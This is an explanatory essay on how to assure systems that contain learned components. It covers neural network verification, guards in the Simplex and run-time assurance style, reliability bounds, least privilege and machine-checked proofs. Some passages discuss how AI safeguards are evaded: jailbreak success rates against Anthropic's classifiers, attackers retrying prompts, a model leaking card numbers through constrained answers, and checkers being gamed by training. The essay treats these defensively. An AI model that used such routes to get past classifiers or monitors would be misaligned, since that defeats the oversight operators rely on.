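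Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had an early success with *Reluplex*, a program that checks whether a neural network always obeys a given rule. They tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 intermediate values, for an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The networks were a compact replacement for a very large table of advice. One rule was that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program proved that several such rules held and found an input that broke another. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem of checking such rules is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

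Since 2020, researchers have compared their programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. For each problem, a program has to prove the property or find an input that violates it before time runs out. The networks tested have ranged from the collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, to an image classifier with about 138 million. The program that won every year from 2021 to 2024, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines refined versions of the two ideas above, carrying simple formulas forward and splitting the problem where they are too loose.

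These sizes can make verification seem more capable than it is. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so a property can cover a large range of real encounters. An image classifier has many thousands of inputs, and the properties proved for large classifiers allow only very small changes to particular images. Large language models are thousands of times bigger than the largest of these classifiers.

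### Robustness and accuracy

Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of limes, so engineers checking the fruit camera usually take one photograph of a lime and prove that the camera gives the same output for every picture that differs from it by no more than, say, 1% in the brightness of any pixel. They call this property local robustness.

A robust answer can still be wrong. A camera that labels everything a lemon is perfectly robust, because no change to the picture changes its answer. If someone mislabelled the original photograph, a proof of robustness would show only that the camera makes the same mistake on every similar picture. Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. If two kinds of apple differ only by a slight shade of red, a camera that provably ignores such differences cannot tell them apart.

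Supporters can argue for robustness alongside accuracy. EASA's definition of learning assurance requires performance, generalisation and robustness, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that safety requirements in the York method always rest on both performance and robustness. A single measurement can also combine the two. Suppose the camera correctly labels 990 of 1,000 photographs held back from training, and a program proves that 900 of those correct answers would stay the same under any small change in brightness. The developers can then report that the camera was both right and provably stable on 90% of the photographs.

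This result is useful because testing the photographs alone would not rule out failures on nearby pictures. But the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of those 900 photographs. To claim anything about the next lime a customer brings to the till, the developers still have to argue that their photographs represent the fruit the camera will see. For a component with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, a proof can cover a much larger share of the possible inputs.

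### Guaranteed Safe AI

The cart's proof has a different weakness, which is that the engineer proved the wrong property. The proof shows that the cart will steer left when there is plenty of free space on that side, but the space might be free because it is the top of a staircase. The cart would then fall even though the proof is valid, and no improvement to the verification program would reveal the mistake.

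Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) try to deal with this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by making the description of the world part of the proof. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the hospital cart, the world model would include the staircase, the cart's braking distance and how quickly people step out of doorways. The specification might limit the chance of a collision or fall to one in a million per trip.

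The proposal is more flexible than its name suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible forms of each part from weak to strong, and a guarantee can be a bound on a probability. The verifier can also check each plan the network produces instead of analysing the network itself, for example by requiring a proof that the cart's next route is safe before the motor starts. In that form, the network needs no credit, and the arrangement looks a lot like a guard. The hospital then trusts the world model, the specification and the program that checks the proof.

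The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple has directed. Bloomfield and Rushby still describe the proposals as speculative in the June 2025 revision of their report.

Stating what a system assumes about its environment, they write, is often the hardest and most error-prone task in system engineering, which suggests why the world model is the difficult part. This is true even of conventional systems, which designers usually place in fairly predictable surroundings. A hospital corridor contains visitors, trolleys and wet floors, and if the world model omits the wet floors, a certificate based on it does not apply to the real corridor.

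The best reply is that every method of assurance relies on assumptions about the world, and a written world model at least lets people criticize them. A nurse could notice that the model leaves out wet floors, an omission nobody could find by reading the numbers inside a neural network. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it works only if the model is small enough for people to review. That may be true for a cart that follows fixed routes, but nobody has shown how to write a world model that covers the consequences of using an assistant that can send messages, write software and give advice, or a specification of which consequences are acceptable.

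### Training and safeguards in language models

The case for building good behaviour into the component is strongest for language models. Much of their work has no exact standard of correctness, so a simple program cannot check it. Judging whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound, for example, requires understanding the paragraph, and at present that means using another learned component.

Developers therefore rely mainly on training. After a model has learned to continue text, they train it further to give answers that human raters prefer, or that another model rates highly against a written list of principles. They want the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Many developers then add classifiers, separate learned components that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Developers usually describe these as part of the product, but by the definitions used here,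 a classifier that blocks an answer is a guard.

Anthropic, an AI developer, measured both layers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It tested a version of its Claude model with 10,000 artificially generated prompts designed to get round the model's training. Training alone stopped only 14% of the prompts, and the other 86% succeeded. With the classifiers added, 4.4% succeeded. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and made the system about 24% more expensive to run.

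Most of the protection against this kind of attack therefore came from the added classifiers. The result is weaker evidence of how the model treats ordinary users, who are not trying to get around the safeguards. Training may be enough for them.

The 4.4% success rate also differs from the camera's failure probability per demand, which assumed a randomly chosen item of fruit. An attacker chooses the demand and can try again. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better, while one who repeats a single bad idea would do worse. As with the manager's planted mistakes at the checkout, the measured coverage is right only if the test prompts resemble what real attackers write.

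Developers can reply that they keep collecting new attacks and retraining the model against them, much as the shop would retrain its camera on the cashier's corrections. Retraining does remove known weaknesses, but it also makes each version of the model a new component. Evidence about the old version supports the new one only to the extent that the developers can show that retraining left the rest of its behaviour intact.

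## The case for guarding the learned component with simpler parts

Retraining would be less of a problem if the safety of the system did not rest on the learned component. The dependability perspective that Bloomfield and Rushby favour aims for this by guarding the component with ordinary software or hardware, which engineers can design and verify in the usual way. The claim that the system is safe then rests mainly on the guards. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement of this kind. One listed benefit is that a manufacturer can redesign the unassured part quickly, even after certification, with few changes to the approval.

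The size of that benefit depends on the guard. The supermarket has to measure the cashier's coverage again whenever it retrains the camera, but a switch that cuts the hospital cart's motor near any staircase works the same way with every version of the steering component.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach their position by elimination. Engineers can keep faults out of a system, stop faults from causing failures (fault tolerance), or limit and repair the damage after a failure. Builders of aircraft software rely mainly on keeping faults out, but Bloomfield and Rushby reject this approach for learned components because nobody yet understands them well enough. Repairing the damage is acceptable only where society can bear some failures. For systems such as self-driving cars, that leaves fault tolerance as the main strategy. Engineers have long used similar protection when a critical system had to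 include commercial software of uncertain origin.

In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque systems an intractable problem and urge engineers to work on the safe use of AI instead of on "safe AI". The case for guards requires only the weaker claim that, for the job in question, checking an action is easier than choosing one.

### Checking only the cases that occur

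To verify the cart's steering in advance, an engineer has to show that it chooses a safe path in every corridor, with every possible arrangement of people and trolleys. A guard only has to check the one path that the steering component has just chosen, in the corridor where the cart is now. Checking a safety property during operation like this is called runtime verification.

The property can be a cautious simplification of what the engineers want. The hospital wants the cart not to hurt anyone, which is hard to express in a program, so the guard might instead require an empty strip a metre wide on each side of the path. It would reject some safe paths, but it would never approve one with a detected obstacle in the strip.

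A runtime check has the disadvantage of coming late. It reveals a problem when the cart is already moving and a patient may be in front of it, whereas a design-stage proof reveals the problem before the cart enters service. The system therefore needs a safe fallback action and enough time to carry it out.

The same checks can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose safety argument includes the claim that it will not hit pedestrians, supported by a lesser claim that it keeps at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer than a metre, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the safety argument itself may be wrong. Engineers call such measurements safety performance indicators.

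### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, developed by Lui Sha, is the best-known design for combining a complex component with a simple one. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Slides from the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple subsystem that performs less well but is highly reliable, and logic that checks for safety and switches between them.

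Sha (2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a system uses a fast new sorting program that nobody has verified. The system checks the program's result and, if it is wrong, sorts the list again with BubbleSort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. Sha points out that the whole system is then provably correct whatever the new component is, even a person sorting by hand. The system also has a guaranteed minimum speed, which a faster verified program would raise.

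The example works because checking a list is much easier than sorting it. Comparing each of a million names with the next takes about a million comparisons, while BubbleSort can need about 500 billion. The check must also confirm that no names are missing, since a list of one name repeated a million times is in order. And the system needs a time limit in case the new program never finishes.

Steering a vehicle is harder to guard than sorting because the system cannot undo a collision the way it can discard a bad list. The guard has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Before each action of the complex controller, the guard works out where that action could take the system by the next check. If the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from there, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The complex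 controller can resume control once the safety margin is large again.

If the system starts in a state from which the simple controller can recover, this rule keeps it in such states. This holds regardless of how the complex controller chooses its actions, so the rule works for a neural network as well as for any other program. It holds only if the guard measures the situation correctly and the simple controller works.

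### When the guard has to act

The timing is easiest to see with a car that is driving towards a stationary obstacle. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond after the guard triggers them, and they then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking rate, the distance the car needs is

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × b) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 16 = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

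The guard must act when the obstacle is 35 metres away. If it waits until 30 metres, the car has only 20 metres left to brake after the delay and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h).

Even 35 metres is enough only under favourable assumptions. Each of the other rows in this table changes one of them:

| Situation | Distance at which the guard must act |
|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay, dry road | 35 m |
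| The guard checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds | 37 m |
| The learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | about 39 m |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 60 m |

The acceleration row matters most to an engineer who doesn't trust the learned controller at all. An engineer who uses the 35-metre figure has to trust the controller not to speed up during the half second before the brakes respond. Without that trust, the engineer has to design the guard for the worst the controller could do.

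ASTM distinguishes between the limit, which the system must never cross, and the trigger threshold, the earlier point at which the guard intervenes. Here the limit is the obstacle, and the threshold is 35 metres before it.

An aircraft's recovery usually can't be calculated from a short formula, as a car's stopping distance can. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this with an onboard computer that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's present position and speed. It finds the smallest margin by which the aircraft would stay within its limits during the manoeuvre, and checks that the aircraft would end in a condition it can safely maintain. If either result is negative, it is already too late for the manoeuvre to keep the aircraft safe. Applied to the car, with full braking as the backup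 manoeuvre, the method gives a margin of 15 metres when the obstacle is 50 metres away.

The Guardrails system also shifts gradually to a backup manoeuvre. When the margin is large, it passes the pilot's or autopilot's commands through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, it blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until at the limit it ignores the original commands.

### A guard that may be perfect

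A simple guard, unlike a complex one, might contain no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this possibility to calculate how safe a system is. They consider a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring it to a safe state. A is complex and will eventually fail, but B is so simple that it is plausible to claim it never will. They call a channel like B "possibly perfect".

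Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand and pB the probability that B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

P(system fails) = P(A and B both fail, given that B is imperfect) × pB

≤ P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB

= pA × pB

The inequality assumes, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last line holds because whether B has a design fault doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once pA is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a randomly chosen demand.

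Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels like this would be wrong, because some demands are difficult for both. The bound avoids this problem by using the probability that B has any fault at all, which is a claim about B's design.

Suppose the cart's steering chooses a dangerous path on one trip in a thousand, and engineers are 99% confident that the circuit that stops the motor has no design faults. The bound is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one collision in 100,000 trips. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would have to be 99.9% confident in the circuit. If they assumed nothing about the steering's reliability, pA would be 1, and the chance of a design fault in the circuit could be at most one in a million, which would require more confidence than most engineers could justify.

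A guard with 99% coverage also gave one collision in 100,000 trips. That guard misses one dangerous path in a hundred in every hospital that uses it. If we are instead 99% confident that a guard is perfect, it will probably never miss one, but there is a 1% chance that it has a fault, and then the cart might collide as often as once in a thousand trips. One collision in 100,000 trips is an average over these two possibilities, and no hospital will necessarily experience that rate.

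The result depends on several conditions that Littlewood and Rushby state openly:

- Perfection means the absence of critical failures, so someone must have identified correctly which failures are critical.
- Very little machinery may connect the two channels, because it could fail too.
- The basic calculation leaves out hardware failures such as worn brakes, though they say it is easy to add them.
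- The assessors must know pA and pB. In practice they have only beliefs about them, and a single misunderstanding can make both beliefs too optimistic.

The last condition can change the answer considerably. Suppose the assessors think there is an even chance that they have misunderstood the hospital's corridors. If they have understood them, pA is one in 10,000 and pB is one in 1,000, but if they have not, pA is one in 100 and pB is one in 10. Multiplying the average values gives about one failure in 4,000 trips, but averaging the two products gives about one in 2,000. Littlewood and Rushby show how to calculate a cautious bound that allows for this from estimates of only three quantities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

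Littlewood and Rushby's work began with the equipment that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was allowed up to one failure in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby think engineers might plausibly have claimed it had no design faults. With 99% confidence in that claim, the bound on both systems failing together would be one in 100,000 demands.

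Neither of these systems is a learned component. To use the bound with one, somebody has to justify a value for pA.

### Geofences and reactor shutdowns

Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example of a guarded learned component is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace called a geofence. Machine learning can control the flight. A conventional navigation system checks the position, and if the aircraft is about to leave the geofence, a conventional guidance system takes over and turns it back. Neither conventional system needs machine learning, because ordinary instruments can measure position. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest similar "virtual cages" for robots.

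As with the car, the guard has to act early. An aircraft that flies straight at the fence at 30 metres per second and turns away at a 30-degree bank needs about 160 metres, plus the distance it covers before the turn begins. The learned component can use only the space inside that margin. The fence also does not prevent collisions within the permitted airspace, so the owner has to keep other aircraft out or find another way to avoid them.

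Designers can sometimes change the job to make a simple guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians. On its own isolated track, it doesn't need that and can rely mostly on conventional engineering.

Nuclear power stations show how to keep a crude guard from acting too often. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards unsafe conditions, a limitation system brings it back while the plant keeps generating electricity. If that doesn't work, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system almost certainly makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which is useful because they are disruptive and expensive.

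Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same sequence for self-driving cars. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system, which can't tell a box from a rock, would brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system in between, which may use machine learning, could change lanes earlier just in case. The middle system doesn't need strong assurance, because its job is to reduce the number of emergency stops and the safety claim still depends on the emergency system.

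### The aviation standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, first approved its standard for these arrangements, F3269, in 2017, and still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. The standard covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the accepted aviation assurance process. Such functions include learned components and commercial products whose source code the manufacturer cannot obtain. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but says that parts of it may apply to other aircraft.

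The standard, which calls the approach run-time assurance, places four assured parts around the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, for example by comparing separate measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. A safety monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. A recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and a switch selects which function's commands reach the controls. The system protects the aircraft only when the monitor can detect a problem and the recovery function can deal with it. For example, the monitor may correctly predict a collision when the aircraft is already too low to pull up.

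The level of assurance these parts need comes from a separate safety assessment of the aircraft, not from F3269. Following the standard also does not guarantee that a regulator will accept the result. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The US military has a similar problem. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) say that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under its airworthiness criteria because the controllers are complex and may keep learning in service. The paper applies assurance arguments to those criteria for a neural network controller with run-time assurance.

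### Trials of guarded systems

The most demanding published example from 2026 is Singletary and colleagues' test of Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter, carried out with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Over five flights they ran 14 scenarios with limits on acceleration, altitude and position, separately and in combination. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. As far as they know, nobody had used this kind of mathematical guard on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

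The commands came from a human pilot, so the flights did not test a learned controller. A pilot trying to break the limits is a severe test in some ways, and the mathematics does not depend on who gives the commands. But a neural network might change its commands faster, or in stranger patterns, than any pilot could. Fourteen scenarios are also too few to show that failures are rare. A guard that failed in one scenario out of ten would have about a 23% chance of passing all fourteen. Confidence in Guardrails therefore has to come mostly from the mathematical argument and from how well the simulated backup manoeuvre matches the real aircraft.

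NASA has flown drones with a guard that runs independently of an unassured autopilot. Ancel (2024) describes tests in which the system assessed risk in flight and could carry out a contingency plan, automatically or through the pilot. The tests were a step towards autonomous flights over cities.

Collins Aerospace, an aviation manufacturer, came closer to testing the full idea, with a neural network for taxiing an aircraft. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes the demonstration, which followed the 2017 edition of F3269. Several different monitors checked for unsafe behaviour, and the engineers used formal methods to verify the design and generate its most critical parts. Cofer reports that the system stayed safe even when the neural network had defects. The dependability perspective predicts this result, although a demonstration cannot show how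 often the protection would fail in service.

Other work has tested learned controllers on simulated aircraft. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned component with a conventional controller and a safety filter that limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. On a model of an F-18 fighter recovering from a loss of control, the combination gave the best overall compromise of the controllers tested. The flight tests support the guards, but the evidence for guarding learned controllers comes from taxiing and simulation.

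### Complexity, false alarms and missing hazards

One objection to adding a guard is that the guard can also fail. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that both the check and the response to it can introduce new failures. They compare this to adding a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, which means engineers must also consider what happens if that system fails. Their remedy is to keep the critical parts small and isolate them from everything else.

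Isolation is never complete, however, because the main controller has to take the guard into account. A self-driving car may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe but have to choose a worse one to avoid triggering the emergency brake. If developers replace the learned controller with one that drives closer to other cars, the car might stay just as safe but stop far more often. They can still change the controller without redoing the whole safety argument, but they have to consider how it will interact with the guard.

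In 2019, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* that they did not know whether layered protection was feasible for systems based on machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) later produced a template for arguing that such a system is safe, with separate guards for its environment, its health and its behaviour. The template also lists ways the argument could fail. The Collins demonstration suggests that guards are feasible for a narrow task like taxiing, but it is much weaker evidence that they are feasible for a car in city traffic.

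False alarms are a more practical worry. Suppose a car's guard checks for obstacles ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle in one of every ten million checks. The guard makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the car will brake unnecessarily about once in 280 hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 36 unnecessary emergency stops a day, some with another car close behind. Littlewood and Rushby note that adding a channel that can trigger a shutdown makes missed shutdowns rarer but may make unwanted ones more common, so they analyse the two separately.

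Raising the threshold for braking would reduce false alarms, but the guard would then miss more real obstacles. Blending commands, as Guardrails does, makes each intervention gentler, and a middle layer like the nuclear limitation system makes interventions rarer. Both add complexity, so they address the second objection but worsen the first. The trade-off is easiest to accept where stopping does little harm. A hospital cart can pause in a corridor several times a day, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

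The most serious objection is that a guard protects only against hazards that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves provide strong evidence for this. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements, and that the failures came from the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down. The designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A guard built from the same analysis could have the same gap, however carefully engineers verified it.

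Cars have many hazards that a simple guard would miss. An emergency brake helps when something is in front of the car, but Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. Some harms involve no collision, such as the dozens of incidents San Francisco has reported in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency services.

Engineers can search for hazards systematically. Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022) did this for a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation, using a method that covers unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts. They used the results to identify the constraints that the guard should enforce, including collision avoidance and a geofence. Such methods make omissions less likely, though none can show that a list of hazards is complete. Safety performance indicators may reveal some of the remaining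 hazards before they cause serious harm.

Advocates of guards can also reply that an overlooked hazard is a problem for every remedy, since developers who don't think of wet floors will leave them out of the training data and the world model too. This is fair up to a point, but a learned component sometimes behaves sensibly in situations nobody planned for, while a guard does exactly what its designers specified. A well-trained cart might slow down on a wet floor even if nobody listed wet floors as a hazard. This is a reason to train the component well even when the safety argument doesn't rely on it.

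The objection is strongest for large language models, but some of their work suits a Simplex arrangement. If a model plans a day's deliveries, a short program can check that every parcel appears once and that no driver works too long, and fall back on yesterday's routes if the plan fails either check. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest running a model several times with slightly different inputs to look for bias, for example by changing only the name on a loan application. They criticize company safety frameworks that rely on adjusting the model itself, an approach they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

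A general-purpose assistant can do almost any office task, so its developers would have to anticipate the hazards of all of them. A conventional guard cannot assess what the assistant writes, but it can still check simpler facts, such as whether the assistant is about to send a payment or delete a file, because those actions pass through ordinary software.

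## The case for limiting what the learned component can affect

A guard would check each of the office assistant's payments before it went out. The owner could instead give the assistant no access to payments. Its mistakes then could not send money to the wrong account, and the owner would not need to know its error rate. This makes reducing dependence attractive for learned components, because their error rates are hard to establish.

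Airport security is a similar case. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, writes that the United States has spent billions of dollars on screening passengers, with fairly poor results. Screeners find fewer than half of the real weapons that people carry through. Reinforced cockpit doors cost $100 million and removed most of the risk. The doors keep dangerous passengers away from the controls without making any passenger more trustworthy.

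### What "trusted" means in security

Anderson follows the US National Security Agency in calling a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. An agency employee who secretly sells the agency's keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. In this usage, calling a component "trusted" is a warning that the security policy depends on it.

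A security policy is a short statement of how a system protects what matters. In one of Anderson's examples, a bank requires credits to equal debits in every transaction and two managers to authorise any transaction over $1,000,000. A dishonest manager acting alone cannot break the second rule, but a fault in the program that counts authorisations could let a large transaction through without two approvals, so the bank trusts that program whether or not anyone has examined it closely.

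Avižienis and colleagues treat trust as a matter of degree, while under the security definition a component is either trusted or not. The difference makes sense because attackers choose their inputs and can try again, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against them. Security engineers therefore try to keep trusted components few and simple enough to check thoroughly.

### The trusted computing base

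A system's trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure could break the system's security policy. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* traces the idea of a small protective core to a 1972 US Air Force study of how to build a computer that stays secure even if its users are hostile. The proposed core was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to reach protected data. It has to resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely.

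Designers usually put this mechanism in a security kernel at the centre of the operating system. If the kernel is correct, faults in other software should not affect security. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why this rarely holds in practice. Military systems enforced a rule that information could move from less secret levels to more secret ones but never back. The program that queues documents for the printer has to read documents at every level, so it runs at the highest one. After printing a document, it should delete the queued copy, but the copy belongs to a lower level, where the kernel forbids the program to change anything. Designers therefore exempted the program from the rule, and the trusted computing base came to include every program with such an exemption as well as the kernel.

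The same problem arose in a system that passed messages in both directions between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Its kernel let messages travel only towards the more classified computer, so all traffic in the other direction had to go through programs exempt from this rule. Verifying those programs took far more effort than the developers had planned.

Rushby proposed starting with separate machines instead. Each user has a private computer connected only to a shared file server, and users exchange information only through files. The file server is then the only component anyone has to trust. The same separation can exist inside one processor if the kernel only keeps programs apart and connects them through specified channels. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) later observed that security kernels still tended to be large, complex and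 unstructured, and he proposed a layered design with the separation mechanism at the bottom.

### Partitioning

Aircraft engineers call this kind of separation partitioning. They used to achieve it by giving each function its own computer, but modern aircraft run several functions on shared ones. Rushby requires that any effect faulty components have on a working component be one they could have had by acting through their specified interfaces.

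Suppose the fruit camera's software runs on the same computer as the till. Under this requirement, however the camera's software fails, the till will receive nothing worse than a wrong fruit name, a meaningless message or silence. The camera's software cannot overwrite the prices in the till's memory or use up the processor time the till needs to print bills. Operating systems routinely keep programs out of each other's memory, but dividing up time is harder. Rushby mentions the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a low-priority task held up an urgent one. In another set of slides, *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby points out that engineers need to trust less software if each partition has its own operating system services and shares only a small kernel.

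Partitioning doesn't stop the wrong fruit name, because the name arrives through the interface the designers intended. The designers also have to decide how much that interface should carry.

Rushby's 1981 paper describes a device that closely resembles a system with a learned component. The device encrypts messages on their way from a computer to a network. The software that handles the computer's messages is too large and complex to verify, so it might let some text out unencrypted. Most of its output goes through the encryption unit, but addresses have to bypass the unit because the network needs to read them. Rushby puts a simple program, called a censor, on the bypass to check that whatever passes looks like a legitimate address. The censor is then the only software in the device that performs a security-critical task.

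The large program could still hide a little information in its choice of addresses, but the censor limits how much. We can estimate similar limits for a learned component. Suppose a language model can see customers' card details and has to sort their complaints into four categories. Each answer can carry at most two bits of information. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so leaking one would take at least 27 answers, whereas a single free-text reply could contain the whole number.

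### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should have only the permissions that their job requires. It comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Anderson's example is a hospital rule that nurses may see the records of any patient who has been in their department's care during the previous 90 days. The rule limits how much an indiscreet nurse can reveal, though it doesn't make nurses more discreet.

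Permissions can also limit the size of a loss. If the office assistant orders stationery with a card limited to £500 a month, it can waste no more than that, however badly it behaves. Better training would make losses rarer but would not cap them. The cap is especially useful when nobody can estimate how often losses will happen.

The principle covers the requests a system can send to a learned component as well as what the component can do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice service has no reason to send its language model questions about how to make chemical weapons, and should be unable to. The model might still answer such a question, but patients would have no way to submit it. Designers also have fewer hazards to anticipate in a single-purpose system than in a general-purpose assistant.

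### Changing the task

Changing a system's job can also greatly reduce dependence on it without improving the system, as with the shuttle bus that Bloomfield and Rushby would move to its own isolated track.

Suppose the bus's perception system overlooks one pedestrian in 100,000. On a shared road where the bus passes 200 pedestrians per trip, the system overlooks someone about once in 500 trips. Now suppose the bus runs on a fenced track, and a person climbs the fence into its path once in 10,000 trips. The system would then overlook someone about once in a billion trips, or once in ten million if trespassers were a hundred times more likely to be overlooked than ordinary pedestrians.

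The safety of the bus now depends on the fence, but engineers know how to build and inspect fences, and a broken one is easy to see. The main drawback is that the town has to find land for a track, and the bus can no longer stop wherever people want to go.

A less drastic change is to keep the vehicle on public roads and narrow its operational design domain. Bloomfield and Rushby note that driving is easier on motorways or in traffic jams than on city streets, so designers could allow a car to drive itself only in those conditions. The car then has to detect when it has left them, and somebody has to show that it does this accurately enough. A fenced track avoids this problem because the bus cannot leave it.

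### Answers that a small program can check

For some tasks, a learned component can do all the difficult work while a small program decides whether to accept the result. The component may have to supply a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes its answer easy to check.

Suppose a hospital uses a learned component to draw up the nurses' rota. If the component finds a rota, a short program can check it against the rules on rest and qualifications. But the component might report that no rota satisfies the rules, and checking this by trying every rota would take far too long. A certificate could show that the wards need seven qualified nurses on Tuesday night and that only six are available, which the program can confirm by counting.

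If the check is complete and correct, no wrong answer gets through, as in Sha's sorting example. The hospital depends on the component only to produce a rota that passes the check, and would have no rota if the component were always wrong. The checker is a guard, but it is easier to build than a car's emergency brake because the hospital doesn't use a rota until the checker accepts it.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that analysis tools or simulators could check many kinds of machine-made plans, software and physical designs in this way. They also apply the idea to decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A component that rejects an application might report that it would have approved it if the applicant earned $5,000 more, and a checker could compare this explanation with the lender's policy. They warn that such explanations can be manipulated, so the checker needs its own model of the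 policy.

An imperfect check is weaker if the component can keep trying. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000. If the component submits 1,000 independent bad answers to the same problem, the chance that at least one gets through is about 9.5%. Training the component on the checker's verdicts could make this worse, because the training rewards any answer the checker accepts, including bad ones.

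### Machine-written proofs

Mathematics comes closest to having a complete check. Lean, a computer language for writing theorems and proofs, includes a small program that checks every step of a proof. If the program is correct and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions. This holds even if the proof is thousands of lines long, and whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

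A reader also has to trust the formal statement of the theorem, because a valid proof can establish the wrong property, as it did for the cart near the staircase. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a shop's takings and costs are written as natural numbers, someone could therefore prove that takings minus costs are never negative, even for a shop that loses money.

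The risk is greater when a language model also writes the formal statement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a popular procedure in which a model translates an informal description into a formal one, a verification tool reports any problems, and the model tries again until the tool finds none. The tool can detect contradictions and gaps in the formal version, but it cannot check whether the translation kept the original meaning, so a person who understands the subject has to read it. Reading the translation is usually much less work than reading the proof.

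In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics papers that one of its models had written, some with Lean proofs and some without. For a result with a Lean proof, readers can ignore how the model found it, but they need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Results without a Lean proof, and any parts of a paper that its Lean proof doesn't cover, rest on the model's reasoning until mathematicians have worked through them.

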